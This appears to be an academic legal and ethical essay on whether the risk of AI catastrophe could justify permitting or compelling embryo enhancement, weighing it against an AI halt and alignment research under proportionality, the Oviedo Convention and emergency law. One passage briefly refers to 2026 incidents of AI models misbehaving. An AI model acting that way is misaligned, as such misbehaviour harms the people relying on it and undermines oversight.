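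Parents who challenge either ban do not have to show that enhancement is the best way to prevent an AI catastrophe, or that it would help at all. The possibility of halting AI development is therefore no objection to lifting a ban. It becomes an objection when a state uses the danger from AI to justify allowing a risk to the child that it would otherwise forbid.

In the United States, parents may have no fundamental right to edit an embryo. Enríquez argues that *Skinner* and later cases on family life could protect parents who edit an embryo to save a child from a deadly disease. He expects the result to depend on whether judges define the right as one to rescue a child or one to "genetically modify offspring". Drabiak objects that a right to be left alone does not include a claim to technology and other people's help to have a certain type of child.

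Enríquez wrote before *Dobbs* (2022), which ended the constitutional right to abortion. In *Dobbs* the Supreme Court asked whether an unwritten right is deeply rooted in the nation's history and tradition, a test that Enríquez had conceded editing would probably fail. Parents who want a cleverer child have a weaker claim than parents trying to save a dying one. An American ban on editing for intelligence would probably need only a rational basis, such as safety.

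A state programme that only encourages enhancement leaves everyone free to decline, so American courts would probably give it wide latitude. In *Maher v. Roe* (1977) the Supreme Court let a state pay for childbirth while refusing to pay for abortions that were not medically necessary. Courts elsewhere might ask whether a subsidy for intelligence demeans citizens who lack the favoured trait, and then apply the full proportionality test. The state would struggle to show suitability, because enhanced adults might join AI companies and raise the risk of catastrophe. It would also have to explain why it had not spent the money on safety research.

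Courts would apply each step of the test most strictly to compulsion. The state's aim would pass, because the survival of humanity is as compelling an interest as a state could have. But a programme that compelled only women whose embryos were likely to score highly would meet the same equality objection as a sterilisation law that exempted embezzlers. To pass the necessity step, the state would also have to show that every less restrictive measure would be less effective.

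### Comparing the alternatives

The less restrictive alternatives include halting AI development, doing more alignment research, and enhancing consenting adults. The table compares them with reproductive enhancement.

| Measure | Speed | Likely effect | Rights affected | Reversibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reproductive enhancement | About 20 years from conception to first adult research | 1 in 100,000 for the example programme, on guessed inputs; possibly harmful | The child's, if edited; the woman's and the couple's, if compelled | Very low, and edits can be inherited |
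| AI halt | Months once agreed, but negotiation could take years | Large if it lasts and nobody cheats | Research, property and privacy; life, if states enforce it by force | High, except for lost benefits and any deaths |
| More alignment research | Can expand now | Unknown | Almost none | High |
| Enhancement of consenting adults | Probably decades | Unknown, with no proven method | The volunteers' own bodies, with consent | Low for brain surgery, but not inherited |

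The clearest advantage of a halt over enhancement is speed. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could locate the large data centres within days or weeks. Negotiating an agreement would take longer. The United States and the Soviet Union negotiated on and off for nine years before they signed the START nuclear treaty in 1991, but that is still only half the time an enhanced child would take to grow up. A halt also acts on the danger directly, whereas enhancement works only if cleverer people later find a solution and others adopt it.

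The effect of alignment research is harder to judge. Scher and colleagues consider the field immature and don't expect it to succeed before superintelligence arrives. Like Yudkowsky and Soares, they would not trust AI systems to do the research instead. Enhancement faces the same difficulty, since its main purpose is to supply better alignment researchers a generation from now. Hiring more alignment researchers now infringes almost nobody's rights. The main danger is that some of their findings would also help companies build more capable AI.

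### Enhancing adults who can consent

Enhancing adults seems to avoid the two largest problems with enhancing children, which are that children cannot consent and take too long to grow up. Possible methods include brain implants, drugs, transplanted cells and gene editing in the adult brain. Benson-Tilsen says he would probably drop his own work to join an adult enhancement project on the scale of the Manhattan Project. Without such a project, he doubts that adult methods would be ready sooner.

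His main reason is the lack of data. Billions of people differ in genes and intelligence, so researchers can learn which variants matter without running an experiment. But a scientist who tries a new brain implant might wait a year and learn about only one volunteer, whose test scores might have risen through practice. Animal tests help little except with safety, because nobody has a measure of animal intelligence that carries over well to humans. If each new version takes months or years to build, and success takes many versions, the work could last decades.

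Adult brains are also difficult to change. They have lost many of the connections and much of the flexibility of childhood, and the skull, immune system and blood-brain barrier all obstruct treatment. Embryo methods benefit from existing work on fertility and inherited disease. Benson-Tilsen thinks their remaining problems are mostly in stem cell biology, where experiments give faster results.

He makes a good case against expecting a quick way to enhance adults. But the necessity test does not require an alternative to be faster. If enhancing adults and reproductive enhancement would both take decades and are equally likely to work, enhancing adults is preferable because they can refuse. His stronger point is that nobody knows a feasible way to make adults much cleverer, and an alternative that may never work cannot count as equally effective.

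His optimism about embryo methods is less convincing. He says they probably do not need testing from start to finish because the data already exist in nature. Existing people show what ordinary combinations of genes do, but they show much less about the extreme combinations he wants to produce or about injuries from editing. Without complete tests, the first enhanced children would be the test subjects, and they could not have consented.

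Apart from timing, another advantage of enhancing adults is that a project could choose volunteers whose judgement and motives other people had observed for years. Yudkowsky and Soares want to enhance people who are already visibly altruistic, a trait that can't be seen in an embryo. Benson-Tilsen instead hopes to enhance so many people that some also turn out wise, creative and persistent. An adult project might therefore need far fewer people to achieve the same result.

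### Whether a halt and enhancement are complements

A defender of enhancement can object that this comparison treats complementary measures as alternatives. In *Why would making humans smarter help?* Yudkowsky and Soares put the halt first because it would provide time for enhancement, and Benson-Tilsen likewise wants a plan for what follows a pause. If humanity needs both measures, the option of a halt does not show that enhancement is unnecessary.

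The hazard-rate calculation supports part of this reply. A halt that cut the annual rate from 10 per cent to 2 per cent would increase the example programme's effect about eightfold, from about 1 in 500,000 to about 1 in 61,000.

But a state that has secured a halt must apply the necessity test again, and the halt also improves the alternatives to compulsion. Alignment researchers would have more time. There might be time for the decades of experiments that some adult methods need. Laboratories could make embryo editing safer before anyone used it, and so many parents might choose enhancement that the state would have no reason to compel others. Even at the lower hazard rate, a programme that compelled a million women would still save only about 0.13 present lives per woman.

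The length of the halt also matters. Scher and colleagues think that five years might lower the risk substantially, though perhaps not enough. Safety researchers could do a good deal in that time, but a child conceived on the day the halt began would be only about four when it ended. A short halt therefore complements alignment research, but a halt would have to last several decades to complement reproductive enhancement.

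The draft agreement also doesn't require enhancement for a halt to end. Its suggested conditions for ending one include years of successful results in alignment research, expert agreement that the methods work, and controls on misuse. Researchers without enhancement might meet those conditions, or they might never do so. Benson-Tilsen is right that governments should prepare for the possibility that they never do, and this is a good reason to fund research into enhancement during a halt. To justify forcing anyone to use enhancement, a government would need evidence that willing people could not do the work.

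### Whether the alternative has to be achievable

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for their agreement does not exist. If a halt will never happen, it seems odd to reject enhancement because a halt would be better.

News from 2026 makes a halt look more conceivable than when the draft was published, but still unlikely soon. In September the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI, Dario Amodei and Sam Altman, joined Elon Musk in asking the industry to slow down. President Trump refused two days later (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*). He wrote that all the country needed was a "SMART PRESIDENT" (CBS News, 2026, *Trump dismisses push for AI regulation despite warnings from tech leaders*). Garekar (2026), in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, judged that major safety laws or global cooperation were unlikely before a serious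 incident.

Later that month, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a bill to ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a new federal department had written safety rules. The bill would also direct the government to seek international agreements (Roll Call, *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders*, 2026). In the same week, Trump repeated his opposition to a "globalist scheme to control" AI.

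Trump and the Chinese leader Xi Jinping have nevertheless begun to talk about the danger. At a summit in September they agreed to hold regular talks on the risks and benefits of "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI, and to open a channel for reporting serious incidents. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, notes that it was unclear which incidents would count. In November the two leaders agreed in Shenzhen that humans should stay involved in major military decisions made with AI, without explaining how this would work (Udinmwen, 2026, in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*). These confidence-building measures resemble the early stages that Scher and colleagues propose, but none of them limits how much computation a company may use.

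Under the necessity test, it matters who is preventing a halt, because courts usually consider the alternatives open to the state whose law is under challenge. The United States and China could halt most frontier development by agreeing to do so. If either compelled women to use enhancement and argued that a halt was politically impossible, it would be using its own refusal as an excuse. A woman facing compulsory egg retrieval could fairly answer that the government should change its AI policy first.

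Neither the United States nor China could achieve a lasting halt alone. Scher and colleagues estimate that an American pause would delay development by about six months before a Chinese company caught up, and that a pause by both countries without global enforcement would delay it by perhaps a couple of years. If China refused every reasonable offer, an American government could more plausibly claim that a halt was unavailable. A small country has a stronger claim still, since it cannot stop the race at all. But it could support a treaty, fund safety research and subsidise voluntary enhancement, so compulsion would not be its only option even without a halt.

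If the comparison counts the difficulty of getting a halt through Congress and past Trump, it must also count the obstacles to an enhancement programme. Most major jurisdictions already prohibit reproductive editing, no clinic can make children as intelligent as the AI argument requires, and voters would probably oppose forced egg retrieval. Of the measures in the table, only alignment research could expand immediately without a new law or technology.

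### Necessity when the effects are unknown

Under Barak's version of necessity, the question is whether an alternative would serve the aim equally well. Nobody can answer that directly for AI catastrophe, because nobody has measured the effect of a halt, of enhancement or of another thousand safety researchers. The result then depends on who has the burden of proof. In *Oakes*, the Supreme Court of Canada placed it on the state limiting the right, which must show that its case is more likely true than not.

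Suppose that a halt, alignment research and adult enhancement each have only a 30 per cent chance of being at least as effective as compulsory enhancement. If those chances are independent, the chance that none of them is as effective is 0.7³, or about 34 per cent. The state would then probably be wrong to call compulsion necessary, even though each alternative on its own would probably be less effective. The chances are not independent, and 30 per cent is a guess, but the example shows how much a state has to rule out to claim that no milder measure would be as effective.

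Judges do not always insist on such proof. Canadian courts now often accept a law that falls within a range of reasonable alternatives, and a government that had to prove the effect of every safety measure in advance could seldom act against a new danger. Alexy limits this tolerance with a second rule, that the more seriously a measure interferes with a right, the more certain its factual premises must be. He expresses both rules in a formula. If the right and the aim matter equally in the abstract, the right's relative weight is

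(*I*₁ × *R*₁) / (*I*₂ × *R*₂),

where *I*₁ is the seriousness of the interference, *I*₂ is the importance of the aim, and each *R* is the reliability of the evidence for it. Alexy scores seriousness and importance as 1, 2 or 4, and reliability as 1, ½ or ¼. The right prevails if the result is above 1.

Forced egg retrieval is a serious and certain interference, so it scores 4 × 1. Preventing extinction also scores 4, but the evidence that enhancement would help rates at most ¼. Dividing 4 × 1 by 4 × ¼ gives 4, so the woman's right prevails. A subsidy puts light but certain pressure on parents, so it scores 1 × 1. Dividing that by the same 4 × ¼ gives 1, a tie, which Alexy would leave to the legislature.

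A defender of compulsion will object that a scale ending at 4 treats extinction as no worse than many ordinary disasters. Alexy allows finer scales, and if extinction scored 64, the result would fall to ¼, which would favor compulsion. The formula therefore cannot determine how much extinction should count, and neither can threshold deontology. It does show why a state still needs evidence about its remedy, however great the danger. The necessity step is a separate barrier to compulsion, because a higher score for extinction raises the value of every measure that might prevent it, including the milder ones.

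A government that wants a halt bears the same burden. It would have to show researchers why a cap on computation is not enough, and Scher and colleagues at least offer measured trends in training efficiency as evidence. It would also have to consider shorter bans and narrower limits on research. But before forcing a woman to undergo egg retrieval and carry a pregnancy, the state would owe her much better evidence that nothing else would work. She could not recover what the state took from her, while a researcher who had to work on something else for ten years could return to the old subject if the ban proved unnecessary.

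## Europe's ban on heritable genome changes and the law of emergencies

Suppose the Portuguese government comes to believe that AI catastrophe is likely enough to justify letting parents edit embryos for intelligence. Lifting its ban would not force anyone to edit embryos. But Portugal belongs to a treaty that forbids such editing, so the government would have to show that the danger from AI excuses a breach, or find a lawful way out of the obligation.

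The treaty is the Council of Europe's *Convention on Human Rights and Biomedicine* (1997), usually called the Oviedo Convention after the Spanish city where governments first signed it. The Council of Europe is an intergovernmental human rights organisation, separate from the European Union. Its court is the European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg.

### What Article 13 forbids

Article 13 allows changes to the human genome only for "preventive, diagnostic or therapeutic" purposes, and only if the aim is not to change the genes of any descendants. Editing an embryo for intelligence fails both conditions, because ordinary intelligence is not a disease and the edited child could pass the change on.

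A government might try to get around the wording in two ways. First, it could say that parents aim only to help their own child and that inheritance is a side effect. The Council of Europe's *Explanatory Report to the Convention on Human Rights and Biomedicine* (1997) does accept some side effects, such as damage to a patient's eggs or sperm from chemotherapy, but only where the purpose is to treat the patient's own body. The child is also a descendant of the parents, so an edit meant only for the child is still meant to change a descendant. Second, the government could call the edit "preventive" because it aims to prevent human extinction. The Convention's supervising committee has since ruled this out in the Council of Europe's *Conclusions of the re-examination process of Article 13* (2022), which defines a preventive intervention as one that aims to avoid a disease or disorder under accepted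 medical standards, such as the World Health Organization's classification. The committee added that nobody may use an embryo edited in this way for procreation, in research or in a clinic.

This wording does not cover embryo selection, because choosing among embryos modifies no genome. When the drafters wanted to forbid selection, they did so expressly, as in Article 14, which bars parents from using assisted reproduction to choose a child's sex except to avoid a serious sex-linked disease. Article 12 comes closer to banning selection for intelligence. It allows tests that predict genetic disease only for health purposes, and the drafters explained that clinics may still check embryos for serious hereditary conditions. An intelligence score predicts no disease, so Article 12 does not literally cover it, but a court might decide otherwise if it considered the drafters' wish to keep predictive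 testing within medicine. Iterated embryo selection is harder to classify. It edits nothing, but it would create several generations of embryos that nobody means to implant, and Article 18 prohibits creating embryos for research.

### Why public safety is no exception

Article 26 lets a state restrict many of the Convention's protections by law where this is necessary in a democratic society for public safety, crime prevention, public health or the rights of others. Portugal could plausibly argue that human extinction is a matter of public safety. However, the second paragraph of Article 26 lists eight articles that no state may restrict on these grounds, including Article 13.

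The drafters also ruled out war as a ground for exceptions, and they left out national security and the country's economic well-being, both of which the European Convention on Human Rights accepts as reasons to limit private life.

Article 5, which requires a patient's free and informed consent, is not among the eight articles protected from restriction. The Explanatory Report gives the compulsory isolation of someone with a serious infectious disease as a typical permitted restriction. Oddly, this means a state could argue that public safety required it to force women to use embryo selection, but not that public safety required it to let willing parents edit embryos. The argument for forced selection would very probably fail on proportionality.

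That ordering is hard to defend if the only rights at stake belong to particular people, since forcing a medical procedure on a woman wrongs her more clearly than a careful edit wrongs a child. It makes more sense if the ban protects humanity as a whole. The drafters wrote that misuse of genetics could endanger "not only the individual but the species itself", and that their ultimate fear was the deliberate production of people or groups with chosen characteristics. The override argument also appeals to the survival of the species, but in 1997 the drafters had no reason to consider the claim that refusing to edit was the greater danger. This is a good reason to reconsider Article 13, but it does not create an exception that the text excludes.

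### Who is bound

The Council of Europe's *Chart of signatures and ratifications* (2025) lists 31 parties to the treaty, including France, Spain, Switzerland, Norway and Türkiye. Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands, Poland, Sweden and Ukraine have signed but not ratified. The United Kingdom, Germany, Ireland, Belgium and Austria have never signed. The United States, Canada, Japan and Australia took part in the drafting and could have signed, but have not. China is not a party either, so the treaty does not bind either of the two countries that matter most in AI.

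The latest change is Armenia's ratification in October 2025, which took effect on 1 February 2026. Armenia made a reservation, a formal statement that it will not apply part of a treaty, to let families with three children of one sex choose the sex of the next. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Convention on human rights and biomedicine* records reservations by several other parties, mostly about organ and tissue donation. None concerns Article 13, and the database lists no withdrawals.

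Portugal can no longer add a reservation of its own, because Article 36 allows one only when a state signs or joins the convention, and only to preserve a law already in force.

Some states outside the Convention, including the United States and China, have their own bans on editing. But a national ban is usually an ordinary law, which a legislature can repeal without proving an emergency. Portugal would have to change any ban in its own law and also deal with the treaty.

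### Derogation from the European Convention on Human Rights

A derogation is a state's formal suspension of some of its human rights duties during a public emergency. Article 15 of the European Convention on Human Rights, a separate treaty from 1950, permits it. The European Court of Human Rights' *Guide on Article 15 of the European Convention on Human Rights* (2023) sets out three conditions:

1. There is a war or another public emergency that threatens the life of the nation.
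2. The measures go no further than the situation strictly requires.
3. The measures are consistent with the state's other obligations under international law.

In *Lawless v. Ireland* (1961), a case about detention without trial, the court defined such an emergency as "an exceptional situation of crisis or emergency which affects the whole population" and threatens the organised life of the community. In the *Greek case* (1969), the colonels who had seized power in Greece in 1967 said they faced an emergency. The European Commission of Human Rights, which then examined complaints alongside the court, added that the danger must be actual or imminent and that ordinary restrictions must be plainly inadequate. It found no emergency that justified the colonels' derogation.

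Governments have usually been more successful in showing that an emergency exists. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the United Kingdom derogated so that it could detain foreign terrorism suspects whom it could not deport. No other European state did the same. In *A. and Others v. the United Kingdom* (2009), the European Court of Human Rights accepted that there was an emergency, although al-Qaeda had not yet attacked Britain when the government derogated. The court reasoned that an attack was imminent in the sense that it could come at any time without warning, and that a state does not have to wait for disaster before it acts. It also declined to require that an emergency be temporary, since the one in Northern Ireland had lasted for years.

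The British judLord Hoffmann had held that terrorism threatened the life of the nation only if it endangered the institutions of government or the country's existence as a civil community. AI catastrophe would meet even that standard. Whether it is imminent depends on how one reads the forecasts. A constant hazard rate resembles the terrorist threat in *A. and Others*, because each year carries some chance of disaster and nobody knows when it will come. A government could also cite the 2026 incidents and the warnings from AI company staff, and the Strasbourg court gives national authorities wide latitude in judging whether an emergency exists. Portugal might therefore satisfy the first condition.

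The second condition is harder to meet because enhancement works slowly. The table uses the hazard-rate calculation, in which AGI causes catastrophe unless enhanced people have already made the world safe.

| Hazard rate per year | Chance of AGI within 5 years | Value of safety in year 40 rather than 50 |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 10% | 8.2 points |
| 5% | 23% | 5.2 points |
| 10% | 41% | 1.0 point |
| 20% | 67% | 0.01 points |

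The more imminent the danger, the less enhancement can do about it. If the risk of catastrophe were 5 per cent a year, a government could still claim that the near-term danger was serious and that enhancement would help in the long term. But enhancement would not reduce the near-term danger, which is what makes the emergency imminent.

The court also asks whether ordinary laws would be enough, whether the measure is a genuine response to the emergency, and whether there are safeguards against abuse. The British derogation failed because it discriminated. Some British citizens posed the same kind of threat as the foreigners, so detaining only foreigners left much of the danger in place and put an unjustified burden on one group. An enhancement law would not restrict AI companies, and a court could reasonably ask why the government had not started with them.

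### Why derogation does not reach Article 13

Even a derogation that met every condition of Article 15 would not lift the ban on heritable changes. Article 15 lets a state depart from its obligations under the European Convention on Human Rights, but the ban is in the Oviedo Convention, which has no derogation clause of its own. The third condition is a further obstacle for Portugal, because it requires emergency measures to respect the state's "other obligations", which include the ban itself, Article 13 of the Oviedo Convention. The European Court of Human Rights does enforce this condition. Its page of recent cases, *Article 15*, lists a 2024 judgment, *Aydın Sefa Akay v. Türkiye*, in which the court found Türkiye's measures inconsistent with its duties on diplomatic immunity.

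Portugal might not need a derogation to permit editing, because no article of the European Convention on Human Rights mentions the genome. Forced egg retrieval, however, would interfere with a woman's right to private life. A state can derogate from that right in an emergency, but not from Article 3's ban on inhuman or degrading treatment, which forced retrieval might well also violate. The judges in *A. and Others* said that this ban allows no exceptions.

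Enforcement is weaker under the Oviedo Convention, which gives individuals no right to sue in the European Court of Human Rights, although they can complain there if the same facts also breach the European Convention on Human Rights. National courts must offer protection against unlawful infringements, and the parties' governments or the supervising committee can ask the European Court for an advisory opinion on interpreting the treaty. A government that ignored Article 13 would still be acting unlawfully, but it might face little beyond domestic lawsuits and diplomatic protest.

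### The Covenant and experiments without consent

The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a United Nations treaty, also binds many countries outside Europe. Its Article 4 allows derogation in an officially proclaimed emergency that threatens the life of the nation, on terms close to those of Article 15 of the European Convention on Human Rights. Each article lets a state suspend only duties under its own treaty, and only in ways consistent with the state's other international obligations.

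In 1984, 31 experts in international law met in Siracusa, Italy, to interpret Article 4. Their Siracusa Principles are not binding, but the European Court of Human Rights quotes them. Under the Principles, a threat to the life of the nation must affect the whole population and endanger its physical integrity, the state's independence or territory, or the basic institutions that protect rights. Each measure must respond to "an actual, clear, present, or imminent danger", and a state may not impose one merely because it fears a potential danger. The UN Human Rights Committee, which monitors the Covenant, has added that derogations must be exceptional and temporary.

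On these principles, a government that relied on the expert surveys would struggle to establish an emergency. A median forecast of 5 per cent with no deadline looks much more like apprehension of a potential danger than evidence of a present one. The 2026 incidents did happen, but the imminent danger they point to is further misbehaviour by AI models, which most people would survive.

Article 7 of the Covenant forbids medical or scientific experimentation on anyone without free consent, and Article 4 allows no derogation from it. The first attempts to edit children for intelligence would be experiments. If a state forced a woman to carry an edited embryo, it would be experimenting on her, and no emergency could excuse it.

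The child's position is less clear, because at the time of the edit there is only an embryo, and legal systems disagree about whether an embryo is a person. The Oviedo drafters could not agree on who counts as "everyone" and left the question to national law. Once the child is born, Article 17 of their Convention limits research on her to study how the edit turned out. Because she cannot consent, a study must be likely to benefit her health directly or, exceptionally, must involve only minimal risk and burden and help children with the same condition. A single blood sample might qualify, but years of invasive tests to see whether the edit had worked would not. Article 17 is another of the eight articles that states cannot restrict for public safety, so a state could not relax it in response to AI.

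### Necessity and the dams on the Danube

International law also recognises a general excuse called necessity, which does not depend on any clause in the treaty that a state breaks. The UN General Assembly's *Draft Articles on the Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001) limit it to acts that are a state's only way to protect an essential interest against "a grave and imminent peril". The act must also not seriously impair an essential interest of the states to which the state owes the duty, or of the international community as a whole.

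The International Court of Justice, the UN's main court, applied an earlier draft of this rule in the Gabčíkovo-Nagymaros case (1997). Hungary and Czechoslovakia had agreed in 1977 to build a system of dams on the Danube. In 1989 Hungary suspended and then abandoned its share of the work. It argued that necessity excused this because the project could harm Budapest's drinking water and the groundwater, plants and animals of the Szigetköz, part of the river's flood plain.

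The judges accepted that the environment was an essential interest, but they rejected Hungary's plea. Hungary had itself spoken of "uncertainties" and asked for new studies. A committee of its own Academy of Sciences had reported that reliable predictions would require at least five years of monitoring after the Gabčíkovo works were finished. The judges accepted that a peril is a risk rather than damage that has already happened. But they said that its existence must be established, that "mere apprehension" is not enough, and that imminence goes far beyond possibility.

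The judges accepted that a peril in the distant future can count as imminent if its arrival is already clearly "certain and inevitable". Hungary could not show this. The judges had a mass of conflicting scientific evidence but found that they did not have to decide which side's was better, because the long-term harm remained uncertain either way.

If the same standard applied to AI, Portugal would almost certainly lose. None of the expert medians exceeds 25 per cent, and the groups that produced them disagree widely. Yudkowsky and Soares think extinction is close to inevitable if anyone builds superintelligence, which seems closer to what the judges required. But governments can affect whether anyone builds it. The more certain Yudkowsky and Soares are that building it would be fatal, the more obvious it is that preventing its construction is another way to avoid the peril.

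A defender could argue that the judges asked for the wrong kind of certainty, because a well-established 5 per cent chance of everyone dying is already a grave peril, just as Russian roulette is perilous before anyone pulls the trigger. This is a reasonable criticism of the standard, and the judges' own remark that peril implies risk gives it some support. But it works only if the 5 per cent is well established. The odds in Russian roulette are known, whereas forecasters of AI catastrophe cannot agree on the probability.

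The plea would also fail because Portugal has other options. Hungary could have protected Budapest's water by regularly depositing gravel in the river below the dam or by purifying the water. Purification would clearly have cost more, but the judges said the extra cost did not decide the matter. The ordinary proportionality test requires an alternative to serve the aim equally well, but the judges did not ask whether gravel would have worked as well as abandoning the dam. A state that pleads necessity therefore cannot dismiss a treaty on AI, or more spending on safety research, just because it would be expensive or slow to arrange.

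A state also cannot plead necessity if it helped to cause the emergency. Hungary had signed the 1977 treaty after many technical studies, asked to slow the work in 1983 and to speed it up in 1989, then stopped it three months later. The judges held that even if there was a necessity, Hungary had helped to bring it about. A party to the Oviedo Convention that had subsidised frontier AI companies while blocking limits on them would face the same objection. San Marino, which is also a party, would not, but its clinics are unlikely to prevent an AI catastrophe.

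Article 26 may rule out a plea of necessity altogether. Under the draft rule that the judges applied, a state cannot plead necessity if the treaty excludes it, even implicitly. Article 26 forbids restricting Article 13 for public safety, and the Oviedo drafters rejected war as an exception, which suggests that they wanted the ban to hold in emergencies. One could reply that Article 26 deals with limits in national law and was not meant to settle when a state is responsible for a breach. No court has had to decide between these readings.

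Even if the plea succeeded, it would only excuse Portugal's breach, and Article 13 would remain in force. Hungary accepted that necessity would not have released it from its duty to compensate its partner. In moral terms, Portugal's breach would be a justified infringement that still required compensation. It is hard to see what could compensate the other parties for a change to a genome that they believe belongs to everyone.

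### Amendment and withdrawal

Portugal could propose an amendment to Article 13. The supervising committee would have to adopt it by two thirds of the votes cast, and governments would then have to approve it in the Council of Europe's Committee of Ministers. Every member state has a vote in the supervising committee, including those that never joined the Convention, such as Germany and the United Kingdom. An amendment takes effect once five parties have accepted it, including at least four member states, and binds only the parties that accept it. Portugal could not use a protocol, an additional agreement on a specific subject, instead, because according to the Explanatory Report, protocols cannot give people less protection than the Convention does.

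An amendment to allow enhancement currently has little chance. The committee reviewed Article 13 between 2020 and 2022 and concluded that the conditions for changing it were not met, even though many scientists were by then interested in editing to prevent disease. Agence Europe's *Council of Europe adopts new Strategic Plan for Human Rights* reports that the Council's plan for 2026 to 2030 aims to strengthen how states carry out the Convention, though the plan also aims to adapt existing legal instruments.

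Withdrawal is much easier. Under Article 37, a party can leave at any time, without giving a reason, by notifying the Secretary General. Withdrawal takes effect on the first day of the month following a three-month notice period. If Portugal's notice arrived on 10 January, Portugal would cease to be bound on 1 May.

Article 13 is absolute for as long as a state remains a party, but any state can lawfully withdraw in less than four months. This undermines the plea of necessity more than any dispute about forecasts does. A breach cannot be the only way to save humanity when withdrawal is that quick and the children the state hopes for will not start work for about 20 years.

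If Portugal left, it would give up the whole Convention, including its rules on consent, organ donation and genetic discrimination, and would still have to respect the European Convention on Human Rights and the Covenant. In theory, it could pass a law that permits editing and then rejoin with a reservation to protect that law, because Article 36 rules out only reservations of a general character. The other parties would probably object that such a reservation defeats the purpose of the treaty.

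### Short emergencies and permanent changes

There are some arguments for handling a danger like AI through emergency law. A slow danger can kill as many people as a sudden one, and a rule that counted only sudden dangers would stop states from using emergency powers against some of the worst. The European Court of Human Rights has already accepted that an emergency can last for decades. Derogation also keeps a state under supervision, because it has to explain its measures to the Council of Europe and defend them in court, whereas a state that withdraws from a treaty owes the other parties no further explanation.

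But that supervision assumes that a state can reverse what it has done. The European Court of Human Rights' *Derogation in time of emergency* (2022) describes derogation as "temporary, limited and supervised". A government must report when its measures have ended, and judges scrutinise them more strictly as the danger fades. A court can release a detainee or reopen a newspaper, but it could not have an edit removed from a ten-year-old, or from any children she later has, if the forecasts turned out to be wrong.

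*Derogations from the European Convention on Human Rights: The Case for Reform* argues that states misuse Article 15 to derogate for long periods in entrenched emergencies. An AI emergency might have no natural end, since the danger would persist for as long as anyone could build the technology. A government that gained emergency powers over reproduction on that basis could keep them indefinitely.

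The usual reason for emergency powers is that ordinary lawmaking is too slow, but here it is fast enough. Delay does have drawbacks, as Benson-Tilsen's model shows. But no clinic can yet edit for intelligence, and Article 13 does not stop scientists from improving the technique in the laboratory if an ethics or regulatory body approves and nobody uses the edited cells to start a pregnancy. Article 18's ban on creating embryos for research does slow that work, but it is not among the eight protected articles. Portugal could fund the research now, hold the public debate that Article 28 requires during the years the research takes, and then ask its parliament whether to leave the convention.

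## Compulsory moral enhancement and the charge that the argument proves too much

If Portugal left the Oviedo Convention so that parents could edit embryos for intelligence, someone would eventually ask why the law should not require them to do so. In a 2008 paper, *The Perils of Cognitive Enhancement*, the philosophers Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu had already argued that the risk of extinction justifies compelling people to become more moral, but they saw making people cleverer as part of the danger.

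### Persson and Savulescu's argument

In *Getting Moral Enhancement Right*, Persson and Savulescu (2011) restate the argument in reply to a critic. They first claim that harming is easier than helping, because staying alive depends on many conditions and a killer needs to remove only one. Most drivers could kill several people today by ploughing into a crowd, but few will ever have the chance to save as many.

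Persson and Savulescu think human morality evolved to suit life in small groups with simple tools, which is how people lived for most of history. By the middle of the 20th century, a few states could destroy the world with nuclear weapons. Persson and Savulescu expect that in this century perhaps millions of people will gain a similar power through biological weapons, nanotechnology, cyberterrorism or AI. Among so many people, a few are bound to want to use it. The result would be what they call "ultimate harm", the permanent end of worthwhile life on Earth.

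Their remedy is moral enhancement, which would use drugs, genetic changes or other biological means to strengthen altruism and the sense of justice. They admit such methods may arrive too late. They say safe moral enhancement should be "obligatory, like education or fluoride in the water" (quoted in Gibson 2022, *Too Clever for Our Own Good?*), because those who most need it are least likely to want it. Suppose ten million people could cause ultimate harm and one in a million of them, or ten people, would. If nine tenths of the public volunteered for treatment but only one of those ten did, nine dangerous people would remain and the world would be hardly any safer.

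The same fear led them, at least at first, to oppose making people cleverer, because cleverer people would speed up science and so put dangerous weapons within more people's reach. Fenton, in *The perils of failing to enhance* (2010), reports their comparison with a lottery that offers a 2 per cent chance of a small gain and a 1 per cent chance of losing everything. They think it would be "almost crazy" to enter, and that people who already live well face a similar choice about further scientific advances. Yudkowsky and Soares also start from the danger of extinction but conclude that humanity needs cleverer people. The size of the catastrophe cannot settle this disagreement, because it supports both arguments equally.

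### The replies of Fenton and Harris

Fenton's main reply is that moral enhancement depends on the science that Persson and Savulescu fear. Nobody knows how to make people more altruistic with a drug, and cleverer researchers would probably find out sooner. She adds that refusing to enhance people also carries a risk of extinction, since cleverer scientists might find a remedy for climate change in time and ordinary ones might not. She objects, too, that further progress looks like a small gain only to people who already live well, not to those who face disease or crop failure. Gordon and Ragonese, in *Cognitive and Moral Enhancement*, likewise argue that putting moral enhancement first would threaten its own development.

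Persson and Savulescu answered similar criticism in 2011 by denying that they wanted to put cognitive enhancement on hold. They had said only that scientific progress was worse in one respect, and they now proposed to pursue both cognitive and moral enhancement, with some of the research directed at morality. They still speculated that technological progress has been bad overall since people acquired the means of ultimate harm, and will remain bad until people can handle those means responsibly.

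On this point Fenton seems right, and the later position includes much of what she wanted. But her reply does not show that cleverer people would make the world safer from AI. Moral enhancement might not make it safer either. Persson and Savulescu worry mainly about a few malicious people, though they agree that incompetence and negligence are dangerous too. A well-meaning team could cause an AI catastrophe by misjudging its own system, and more altruism would not make the team more competent.

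In 2011 Persson and Savulescu were answering John Harris, whose paper *Moral Enhancement and Freedom* (2011) argues that moral enhancement must consist largely of cognitive enhancement. His best-known objection concerns freedom. As Gibson summarises it, a treatment that reliably prevented ultimate harm would have to stop people from acting badly, and people who cannot act badly deserve no credit for acting well. Persson and Savulescu reply that a morally enhanced person would act for the same reasons as someone who is already good. We do not think kind people are less free because cruelty is psychologically impossible for them.

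Persson and Savulescu imagine a computer called the God Machine that monitors everyone's thoughts and intervenes only when someone is about to commit a gravely immoral act such as murder, torture or rape. It then changes the person's mind without their noticing. In *Moral Bioenhancement, Freedom and Reason* (2016), they accept that interfering with freedom is bad in itself and that only preventing something worse can justify it. They hold that the machine meets this test because nobody has a right to commit atrocities. Harris (2016), in *Moral Blindness*, asks in response whether anything that denies people the chance to choose to be good could count as moral enhancement.

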